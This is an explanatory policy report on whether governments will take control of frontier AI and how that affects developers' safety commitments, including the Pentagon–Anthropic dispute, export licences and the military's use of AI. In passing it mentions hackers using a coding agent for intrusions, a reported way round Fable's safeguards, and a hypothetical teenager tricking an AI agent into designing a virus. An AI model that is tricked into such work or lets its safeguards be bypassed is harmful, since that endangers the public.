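# Will governments absorb frontier AI, and what happens to developers' safety commitments?

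## What does it mean to say that the state will absorb frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the few companies that build them. The best-known American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). Their main rivals are Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. These companies often publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of export controls on AI, estimates that two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

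Most of these companies have made public promises about safety, covering what customers may not do with their models, what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and who inside the company can overrule whom. Some writers on AI policy argue that governments will draw the most capable systems into their military, security and economic institutions, and that companies will loosen their promises as a result. Others agree that governments will push for this, but deny that the pressure will determine the outcome. Absorption means that state institutions come to depend on frontier AI, to direct it, or to own it.

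Governments want frontier models for several reasons. The military reason is speed. The US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the newest models into service within 30 days of public release and told them that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what its makers intend.

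Computer intrusion concerns security agencies as both attackers and targets. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used its coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations, with the agent doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that by July 2026, in British and American government tests, the strongest closed models were breaking through a simulated corporate network in six or seven attempts out of ten, a task that takes a human expert about twenty hours. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. Governments also have an economic reason to want access, because a country without it loses defensive tools and its firms lose productivity relative to competitors elsewhere.

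### Degrees of absorption

The state absorbs frontier AI least when it is an ordinary customer, which accepts the supplier's terms or goes without the product. *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies* (Intelligence Community News) reports that the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Fortune (2025) added that xAI had joined a federal purchasing list that made its products available to every government agency.

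A government can also set terms as a customer. In the January memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. Under that wording, only the law, not the supplier, limits how the department uses a model.

The state can also decide who outside government may have access to a model and when. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including one working inside the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to a milder restriction. At the administration's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the government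 had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI called the step voluntary and said that it did not want such a process as a "long-term default". By 8 July the White House had approved the wider launch, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

In August 2025 the US government became a part-owner in the AI supply chain when it bought 9.9 per cent of the chip maker Intel. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 equity transactions, of which this was the largest in semiconductors. Stakes in the American frontier developers themselves have been discussed. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's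 chief executive, was floating a five per cent public share in the leading companies. When an interviewer later asked Donald Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Part-ownership need not bring much control, since the same article reports that the Intel shares came without a board seat.

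At the far end, the state is an operator that builds or runs the systems itself. This is still hypothetical. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) works out what safeguards a single US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all cognitive work) would need, but takes no view on whether such a project is likely. It is easier to imagine a government running a model that a company built. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), a preprint on the AI industry and national security, points out that a government holding a model's weights can run the model on its own terms, whatever the vendor's policy or finances. The government would then operate a copy of the model without having absorbed the company.

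A government need not move through these degrees in order. It can control access to a product that it refuses to buy. When the Commerce Department stepped in last June, the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier. The Pentagon did so after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use.

It also matters which institution absorbs frontier AI, because military, security and economic institutions do not all want the same thing from a developer. In the military, Hegseth opened the GenAI.mil platform to Pentagon staff on 9 December 2025. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) describes it as a service built on Google's Gemini for tasks such as research and drafting documents. Among security institutions, the National Security Agency runs voluntary tests of advanced models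 under an executive order of June 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Commerce Department, an economic institution, issues export licences. A military buyer may want fewer restrictions on a model while a licensing office wants more.

### Three kinds of safety commitment

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to limit how its AI is built, released or used. These promises differ in who can change them and in what happens if the developer breaks them.

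A usage restriction is a rule on what customers may do with a model. For example, OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions. A company can change a rule on its own if the rule appears only in its published policy, but both parties must agree to change a contract. For this reason, Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* strongly objects to a buyer signing such clauses and then demanding their removal. It argues that the buyer should find another vendor instead.

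A developer can in principle enforce a usage restriction through contract law, but in practice much depends on whether it can see and block what the customer does. OpenAI said that, for GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model would review higher-risk conversations and could withhold an answer. A government that runs its own copy of a model can leave out such a check. Public law does not always fill this gap. As Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, the European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely.

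A safety framework is a published plan that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In these frameworks, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, the company names "tripwire" capabilities and tests for them. If a model has one, the company must respond, perhaps by telling a government, adding safeguards, or halting release or even development. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that Sol had stayed below its framework's "Critical" level for cyber capability, because in tests against the Firefox and Chrome browsers the model found the beginnings of an attack, though it never produced a working one. But the thresholds can be vague. When Hastings-Woodhouse surveyed the frameworks in September 2025, only xAI's specified which benchmarks it would use, and even xAI had not fixed the scores that would trigger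 a response.

The developer writes its own safety framework, runs or commissions the tests, judges the results and can revise the framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, finds no forum before which a company must justify its safety decisions, which is slightly too strong for late 2026. The paper acknowledges that SB 53, a California law on frontier developers, has partly filled the gap left by the federal government. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI over its testing practices, a suit the company called unfair. The remaining enforcement comes, unevenly, from staff, customers and the company's concern for its reputation.

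Governance arrangements, such as trusts, charters, board committees and outside evaluators, determine who can change or enforce the other promises. For example, six companies signed an accord on AI controls with the White House in September 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. A board can usually dissolve a committee it created, but a charter or trust is harder to alter because its own rules and company law determine who must consent, and a court may hold the company to them. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment and the administration's displeasure, but not legal enforcement.

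Different degrees of absorption affect different safety commitments. A state that buys AI and wants its own terms comes into conflict with the developer's usage restrictions. If the state acts as a gatekeeper, it takes over part of the decision that a safety framework leaves to the company. State ownership mostly affects governance arrangements, because shares can carry votes.

### Three claims that can come apart

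People who say that the state will absorb frontier AI, and its safety promises with it, are making three claims. The first is that states will absorb frontier AI, the second is that absorption puts pressure on safety commitments, and the third is that this pressure is strong enough to override them. Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

The prediction of absorption gains support when a government moves to a heavier degree of control and stays there after the officials who began it have gone. Long contracts, a permanent review of new models, voting shares or a state laboratory would all count. Retreats count against it. On its first day in office the Trump administration withdrew a Biden-era requirement that companies submit safety test results to the government, and in May 2025 it rescinded a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. Both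 retreats are weak evidence about the long run, though, because by June 2026 the same administration was demanding export licences for running models and vetting OpenAI's customers.

Evidence of government pressure consists of demands, such as contract clauses, purchasing rules or threats. Hegseth's memorandum is about as direct as such evidence gets. It orders the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Evidence against pressure would be agencies that buy on the developer's terms and renew without complaint, or that ask for stricter safeguards. OpenAI's description of its Pentagon contracts suggests this, but it comes from the company itself, and much depends on the exact wording of the clauses. The White House accord also applies a kind of pressure, but towards more auditing.

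The third claim is the hardest to test because pressure is decisive only if it makes a developer drop a commitment it would otherwise have kept, and we cannot observe what the developer would otherwise have done. Good evidence would be a promise withdrawn soon after a specific demand, with documents or testimony linking the two, while similar companies that faced no demand kept theirs. Evidence against the claim would be a developer refusing a demand and keeping its promise, or dropping a promise for some other reason. Developers have many other reasons to do so. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues, for example, that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the market rewards others for following.

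Timing alone can therefore mislead about whether one event caused another. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* covered both Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon and the company's removal of a core safety commitment. The Pentagon was objecting to usage restrictions, but the commitment Anthropic removed was part of its safety framework, so a claim that the conflict caused the removal needs separate evidence.

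A state can also get what it wants without the developer giving up anything, by switching to a company that accepts its terms. This report calls that supplier substitution. Constantin reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief had confirmed that 90 per cent of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic. By the definition above, that shift is not a sign of decisive pressure, but Anthropic's limits now govern far less of the American military's use of AI. Someone studying whether companies keep their word could therefore reasonably judge the episode differently from someone studying how armies will use AI.

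### Predictable pressure and decisive pressure

Much of the case for the thesis rests on history, which provides better evidence that governments will apply pressure than that the pressure will work. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, on the grounds that adversaries would otherwise gain secure communications. Anyone who understood what encryption could do for an enemy might have predicted the attempt, but it failed. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared the software, industry lobbied, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls.

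Grogan uses cryptography for the opposite purpose. He lists it with nuclear energy, the internet, space launch and telecommunications as strategic technologies that came under state control by different paths, and concludes that AI will follow. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Grogan's evidence on cryptography is the munitions classification and the government's demand for access to keys, which came, in his words, "before the technology distributed beyond regulatory reach". He also predicts control over strategic applications, above all in national security, rather than over the technology as a whole. His list is reasonable evidence that states will assert authority over frontier AI, but much weaker evidence about whether a given company will give up a given promise.

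The encryption case also doesn't show that pressure on AI developers will fail. Woodward and Rogoyski compare encryption software to open-weight models, which people can also copy and share easily. But a closed model runs on servers that its developer controls or rents, and the Commerce Department can write to that developer directly.

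## Why would governments take control of frontier AI?

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast that the US government will take charge of frontier AI in June 2024, well over a year before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his manuscript *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be under way by 2027 or 2028.

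Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to follow AGI within a few years, and he thinks it will probably make the whole existing US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Most officials did not believe this in 2024. He thinks they will change their minds as models improve, and that a frightening demonstration, such as a model helping a novice make a bioweapon, will remove any remaining doubt. He compares this to early 2020, when American politicians went from playing down the coronavirus to appropriating more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. Once officials are convinced, he argues, they won't leave the technology with start-ups, which can't keep Chinese spies away from the model weights and shouldn't hold the equivalent of nuclear command. He also expects start-ups to compromise safety as they race one another.

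He leaves the form of the project open. The companies might become defence contractors like Boeing, or enter a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers, or merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). He notes that even these arrangements would give companies an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one.

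Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, yet most of the chapter gives reasons why the government *ought* to step in. Those reasons support a prediction only if officials notice them, accept them and act on them in time. His own account of the Manhattan Project offers mixed evidence that they would. Washington at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi about $6,000, and for months an American committee ignored a British finding that a bomb was inevitable. Aschenbrenner concludes that governments act late but do act. His timeline is less certain than his account of why the government would step in. Kannegieter (2024) objected within two months that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny, and if progress is slower, the government has more time to settle for something short of a government-run AGI project.

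According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The paper also claims that the Chinese state has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Officials who believed this would have a reason to intervene even if they doubted Aschenbrenner's claims about superintelligence.

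### Control without ownership

In August 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, published *Soft Nationalization*, which accepts much of Aschenbrenner's reasoning but rejects the outcome he predicts. They observe that private American companies lead the field, that advanced AI will affect national security and the balance of power, and that the US government gives very high priority to staying ahead of rivals such as China. They conclude that the government will gradually tighten its control over the companies, using whatever policy tools seem necessary at the time. They call this process soft nationalisation, and they predict it without endorsing it.

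Cheng and Katzke think a full takeover unlikely. It would remove the competition that, in their view, helped to put America ahead. It would also mean cutting the AI laboratories out of companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, and perhaps buying the chip maker Nvidia, then worth three trillion. Most of the weight, though, falls on their further point that the government can probably get what it wants for less. They list thirteen sets of levers, each running from light to heavy:

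| What the government acts on | A light lever | A heavy lever |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key data | Permanent officials inside the company |
| Management | Advisory posts | Choice of executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of teams into a federal AI agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Ban on research above a threshold |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor |
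| Uses | Reports on how customers use models | State control over every use |
| Computing power | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Compulsory state employment |
| Research | Classification of some results | State ownership of the intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Compulsory audits by government agencies |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal off-switch |
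| Shares | A minority stake | Full acquisition |
| Profits | Limits on shifting profits abroad | Capped returns or compulsory profit-sharing |

The licence demand to Anthropic and the vetting of OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, both in June 2026, were controls on customers much like those the list describes. The list fits the dispute over military use less well. Under "uses", Cheng and Katzke imagined the government forbidding autonomous weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, but in 2026 the developer wanted limits on both and the Pentagon wanted those limits removed. The list doesn't include making a company lift its own restrictions.

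The concept of government control can also be too broad to be useful. Banks and airlines file reports and admit inspectors, and nobody calls them nationalised. If a reporting duty or a contract counts as control, the prediction that control will grow is almost bound to come true, and we learn little from it about what happens to safety commitments. A prediction about the stronger forms of control in the table would be more informative. The government buys a company outright in only one of Cheng and Katzke's three scenarios, set in 2035, when a biotechnology start-up finds that its model can design viruses to kill chosen ethnic groups. In the other two, it uses measures such as travel restrictions, clearances and board seats.

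A commenter on the essay objected that obstacles such as share prices and lawsuits would protect an ordinary industry from full nationalisation, but that a government truly afraid of superintelligence would find a way round them. A co-author replied that ownership is different from control, and that officials might take three to five years to become that worried and would try smaller measures in the meantime. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that how far the state goes depends on how alarmed it becomes, so Aschenbrenner's project remains a possible end point.

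China's example gives some support to the idea that a government can control AI companies without owning them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 article, argues that Beijing can already steer its AI companies through data rules, model registration, state-owned partners and the allocation of computing power. Seizing a laboratory would add little to this control and might drive away the engineers who make it valuable. China may therefore have less need to nationalise its developers, even though it is the government best able to do so.

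### A private veto over a power like nuclear weapons

When the Pentagon moved against Anthropic at the end of February 2026, the debate over government control of frontier AI shifted from a forecast to a particular company. Within days, the technology business writer Ben Thompson made the government's case in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*.

Thompson considers international law empty because no one can enforce it against a powerful state. He argues that force is what counts between states, and that some weapons change what even the strongest can do. The United States can bomb Iran, but it can't bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Thompson then cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in January that selling advanced chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson reasons, a company that builds it and dictates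 terms to the armed forces is creating a base of power that could rival them. He thinks no government would tolerate this. He concludes that Anthropic must leave decisions about use to Congress and the President, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson distinguishes this argument from one about democracy by Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, who holds that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should regulate the military. Thompson agrees with Luckey but calls his own argument "more basic and brutal", and it would apply to any state, whether or not its government is elected.

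Thompson first remarks that one could see the dispute as ending properly, with the Pentagon dropping Anthropic's models and finding a replacement. On that view, this was a disagreement between a buyer and a seller, which the Pentagon could settle by buying from someone else. The rest of the essay depends on taking Amodei's comparison literally, which broadens the question from what Anthropic lets the government do with its models to what Anthropic may do at all.

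A few days later, the economics writer Noah Smith made a related argument in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that a state can't make laws or protect anyone without a monopoly on the use of force, which is why Americans may own a rifle but not a tank with a working gun or a nuclear bomb. People in the AI industry, including Amodei, expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon. Smith argues that if a few companies kept full control of it, their chief executives would be warlords and the US government would be subordinate to them. He therefore expects any state to try to seize control "in some way" once AI looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction, and he thinks the companies could only submit or overthrow the state. He reaches this conclusion even though he is a friend of Amodei's and dislikes Hegseth's conduct.

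A monopoly on force limits who may use or possess force, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply it. Anthropic was refusing to let its product be used for two purposes, which no more breaches that monopoly than a gunmaker turning down an army contract does. Smith could answer that a company holding a system that could defeat the army is a threat, however well it behaves now. I think that answer works, but it is an argument for state control of development at every leading laboratory, and deleting two clauses from one company's contract would do almost nothing to achieve that.

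Smith's second argument is that members of the public could use AI as a weapon. He imagines a teenager who tricks an AI agent into designing a lethal virus and ordering a sample from a laboratory. Governments allow cars, which can also kill crowds, because the economy needs them, but he suspects the main reason governments don't regulate AI agents like weapons is that nobody has yet committed an atrocity with one. This argument supports regulating what companies sell to everyone and has little to do with the terms of a Pentagon contract.

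### When developers call their own models dangerous

Thompson built his case on Amodei's own words, and the Cairo Review article treats that as a general pattern. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at breaking into computer systems, and gave access only to selected organisations. According to the article, a company that does this has already conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too important to release like ordinary products.

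Two months later Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson sympathised with cynics who regard such warnings as marketing. US officials took them more seriously. Anthropic said that the government believed it knew of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and press reports suggested that Amazon's cloud business had raised the alarm. This episode led to the licence demand of June 2026. Thompson thought the administration was "very likely wrong about Fable", according to a summary in Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War*, an index of his articles, but held Anthropic ultimately responsible.

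When a company warns that a model is too dangerous for an ordinary launch, it gives officials a motive and a public justification for taking control, and it can't easily dismiss the alarm it raised. The warning doesn't imply that the state should decide, however. A company that holds a model back is exercising private control, and its restraint could equally be a reason to leave it in charge. If a frank report under a safety framework leads officials to demand a licence, developers also have a reason to be less frank.

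The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington further toward control of frontier AI: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, especially if its developer admits it; a major advance that officials learn about too late; military dependence on frontier models; and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Developers have some influence over the first two through what they disclose, but government intervention could follow either from admitting that a model is dangerous or from keeping an advance secret.

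### Does AI confer decisive power?

With their differences set aside, these writers share an argument:

1. Frontier AI will give decisive power to whoever controls it.
2. States do not leave such power under a private veto.
3. States have the means to take control.
4. So states will take control of frontier AI.

"Take control" could mean that the state regulates particular uses of AI, that an army gets a restriction removed from its contract, or that the government owns or runs development. These claims need very different amounts of support. An army might object to a supplier's restriction even in a contract for lorries, so we can explain its objection without assuming that AI gives decisive power. The case for state-run development depends on a strong version of that assumption, so accepting the claim about contracts is not enough reason to accept the claim about ownership.

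In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel disputes the premise that AI confers decisive power. He argues that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI resembles industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, and he says free societies responded by regulating those weapons and particular uses, without giving the state command of every factory. The comparison captures the breadth of AI well, but it fits war less well, because free societies do claim priority over factories in emergencies. One of Patel's own examples is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which he describes as a law to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War.

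Patel also points out that the Pentagon had about half a dozen other suppliers, so it could not plausibly claim that it had to override one company's property rights to get a vital capability. He accepts that if a single company had an insurmountable lead and could take over the world, it should not be private. His disagreement with Thompson and Aschenbrenner is therefore largely about how the market will develop. They expect power to become concentrated among very few actors, while he expects many competitors at every level of the supply chain.

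If Patel is right, competition makes seizure unnecessary, but it does little to preserve the limits companies set on how their models are used. He calculates that with a cheap open model, analysing one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million surveillance cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold annually. A government could then carry out mass surveillance with a model that nobody can withhold. Patel concludes that protection against this has to come from laws and political norms, since some vendor will always be willing to supply the government.

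Others doubt that AI will be decisive soon enough to matter here. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a "normal technology", important but limited by how fast institutions learn to use it. On this view, absorption would resemble the armed forces' dependence on computers, and governments would never have to subordinate or crush their AI companies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* in March 2026 that the Trump administration itself thought progress had begun to plateau the previous summer. If he is right, fear of a company holding the equivalent of nuclear weapons can't explain what the Pentagon did. The June export licences suggest that at least some officials took the dangers more seriously by then.

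Thompson and Smith could answer that their arguments were always conditional. Thompson says that current models don't rival the US military, and Smith ties the state's reaction to the point when a weapon of mass destruction becomes likely. That protects them from the objection, but a conditional argument about future AI doesn't establish when a takeover would happen, and it is a weak explanation for a contract dispute over the AI of early 2026.

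### Do states refuse private vetoes?

This is false as a generalisation about military purchasing. Ball points out that defence contracts routinely contain limits set by the supplier. A telecommunications company may exclude certain countries, and a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. He grants that Anthropic's terms felt different because they looked more like policy than engineering, closer to an order not to fly above some altitude than to a warranty that lapses there. He thinks the military probably shouldn't accept policy limits, and that companies probably shouldn't seek them. But the Biden and Trump administrations had both accepted Anthropic's, and no law separates the two kinds of limit. In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2026), he added that procurement experts had told him "all lawful use" was itself an abnormal term, which a missile contract,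 for example, doesn't contain.

Thompson and Smith can limit their premise to truly decisive power, where ordinary procurement is a poor guide. But nuclear weapons are then almost their only precedent, and they must again address whether AI belongs in the same class.

The word "veto" also covers two worries. One is that a supplier might refuse to sell, which leaves the army free to buy elsewhere. The other is that a supplier might be able to switch off a system in the middle of an operation, which would give it power over the army. Patel supports Anthropic's stand, but the second worry concerns him enough that he would probably have refused the contract if he were defence secretary. He asks how the Pentagon would feel if Elon Musk reserved the right to cut off Starlink, his satellite service, in any war that Musk thought Congress had not authorised. In reply to a similar worry, the podcast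 host Robert Wiblin says that Anthropic could not have cut the military off suddenly under its existing contract (Wiblin 2026).

Ball objects mainly to the Pentagon branding the company a supply-chain risk when it could have cancelled the contract, advised its other contractors against similar terms, and written a procurement rule for AI in classified work. He argues that the Pentagon threatened every business in America with ruin unless it dealt on the government's terms. He compares this to the military asking Google for everyone's search history and threatening the same punishment if Google declined. In his view, owners who can't decline a sale no longer have private property in any useful sense. He also warns that such threats could hurt American companies abroad. Foreign customers distrust Chinese technology companies because they see them as assets of the Chinese military, and American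 companies have profited from being seen differently.

Smith answers that law, norms and property are not the issue, and Ball's objection does not refute this as a prediction of what states will attempt. But Smith and Thompson also advise Anthropic to yield, and the objection weakens that advice, because whether a company should yield depends partly on whether the demand is lawful and whether a court will block it. Wiblin accuses Thompson of moving from what powerful actors predictably do to what others should accept. This is partly fair, since Thompson does write that might makes right, but he also argues separately that voters choose the President and Congress, while nobody elected Amodei. Thompson wants new laws to deal with AI surveillance.

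Ball doubts that Congress will pass such laws soon, and warns against equating democratic control with government control. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to want the military free to use it however it likes. A poll can't settle who has authority over the armed forces, but this one makes it harder to present Anthropic's limits as an affront to the public. Patel rejects the choice between company and government control. He argues that nobody is qualified to steer the development of superintelligence, and that the failings of private companies don't show that the Pentagon or the White House would do better. He would have different companies train their models on different values and let users choose among them, which would work only while several companies stay near the frontier.

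### Why act against only one company?

Wiblin argues that if officials believed companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, they would have acted against the whole industry. They would have worried about incompetent developers and stolen designs, asked Congress for new powers, and tried to keep AI researchers on their side. In March 2026 he saw the government punishing one company over contract terms, although that company had done the most to warn it about these dangers and offering the Pentagon a looser contract would not make a rival safe.

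Thompson could answer that he objects to a power that openly asserts its independence, and that a company accepting the government's terms has taken the subordinate place he describes. On this reading, the government needed to act only against the company that resisted. But agreeing to a contract clause shows only that a company is compliant today. The company continues to build the same capabilities, and may become less compliant once it has them.

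This objection is weaker against Smith, because he names Sam Altman and Elon Musk alongside Amodei as possible warlords. He could reply that governments start clumsily, with whichever company has annoyed them, and extend their control to others later. Events since March support him a little, since OpenAI's staggered release and the White House accord both involved companies other than Anthropic. But these steps are much milder than those a government would take against private nuclear arsenals, so they fit soft nationalisation better than the nuclear analogy.

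### Do states have the means?

The US government has many ways to hurt an AI company. *AI Policy Levers* reviews how the government's existing legal powers might apply to AI research, development and deployment. Patel points to permits for the power plants that data centres need, antitrust enforcement, and federal contracts with the cloud and chip companies that every developer relies on.

A government can hurt a company more easily than it can take over its work. If it destroyed Anthropic, as in Thompson's second option, it would remove a rival but lose a supplier. If it seized a model's weights, it would have a working copy of that model, but developing new ones would still depend on researchers who can resign. This problem, which Beijing also faces, is a reason to expect governments to try to control particular decisions before they try to control companies. In the United States, The Cairo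 Review expects officials to seek visibility first, through tests and reports, then a say over training and release, and then the integration of some models into classified work. It treats formal nationalisation as a last resort, after a crisis or once milder measures have failed.

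## How far have state institutions taken in frontier AI?

The Pentagon was using Claude for classified work in 2025, before the US government began to vet new releases in June 2026. The Cairo Review expects these steps to come in a different order.

It is hard to judge from press releases how far state institutions have absorbed frontier AI, because they tend not to distinguish between announcing an agreement, having access to a model, using it and depending on it. Officials can announce an agreement months before staff can log in, and staff who have access may not use it. Even people who use a model every day may be able to manage without it. An institution depends on frontier AI only if its work would suffer when it lost access to the model.

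### What the Pentagon paid under the 2025 contracts

The four Pentagon contracts of July 2025 were capped at $200 million each, hence the figure of "as much as $800 million" in BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. The Pentagon initially committed about one per cent of that. OpenAI had signed a month before the others, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the government had obligated (legally bound itself to pay) just under $2 million to the company.

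The contract database HigherGov still showed $2.0 million for OpenAI when the record last changed, on 31 March 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. HigherGov lists $1,999,998 for Anthropic and values Google's whole agreement at the same sum. EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) gives identical terms for a fourth company, AIQ Phase LLC, through which xAI presumably signed. The records for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase date from 2025, so the Pentagon may have added money since.

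These small sums may understate the military's use of the models, because money also reached the developers by other routes. In October 2025 US Cyber Command gave OpenAI a one-year, $3.5 million contract for AI training, according to HigherGov. That is more than the Pentagon had obligated under OpenAI's "$200 million" agreement. Claude reached much of the department through Palantir, a data analytics company approved for classified work. The announced ceilings are a poor measure of either spending or use.

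### From log-ins to daily work

The Department of War's GenAI.mil platform, which serves more than three million military staff, civilians and contractors, opened in December 2025 with only Gemini. Officials promised that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. In February 2026 the department announced the ChatGPT deal in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By mid-June OpenAI was planning a July launch (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Staff got ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, for use with sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT arrived more than six months after it was announced, despite Hegseth's 30-day target for new models. The dispute with Anthropic derailed the plan to add Claude.

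The department's user counts rise steeply but don't all measure the same thing. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on 12 June that it had just 80,000 AI users in December and that 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people were now using AI "every day". The daily figure is hard to believe if he meant GenAI.mil, because the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, said at about the same time that 1.6 million people had ever used that platform. Nearly all of them would have had to be daily users.

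The number of prompts, or requests typed to a model, also counts against his claim. In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported department figures of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per person since the launch. That is roughly two a week for someone who joined on the first day. If 1.5 million people had typed one prompt a day, they would have reached 57 million in 38 days.

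In September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that figure to a senior Pentagon official. It is well over half of the workforce Michael had mentioned. A weekly count is more useful than a count of everyone who has ever logged in, which can only rise, because it can fall if people lose interest. ChatGPT and Grok were added a few weeks earlier and may have drawn in curious newcomers, so one week of high use doesn't prove that people use the platform regularly. But it is fairly strong evidence that a large part of the department now uses frontier models, rather than just having access to them.

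Much of this use seems to be office work. Early users quoted by BGR liked the platform for writing memos, making slides and drafting award nominations, while others doubted it could do much more. One defence official called it "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into", meaning products that don't work together and are hard to leave. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes more ambitious uses. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, told a conference on 6 November 2026 that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. He said another agent had cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are the builders' own figures for tools they want other units to adopt, and they don't include error rates.

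In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that his department had offered only usage figures as evidence of success. She asked how it tests the accuracy of different companies' models against each other, and how it checks AI-generated targeting information. An auditor would need the same information to tell whether the tools improve the department's work.

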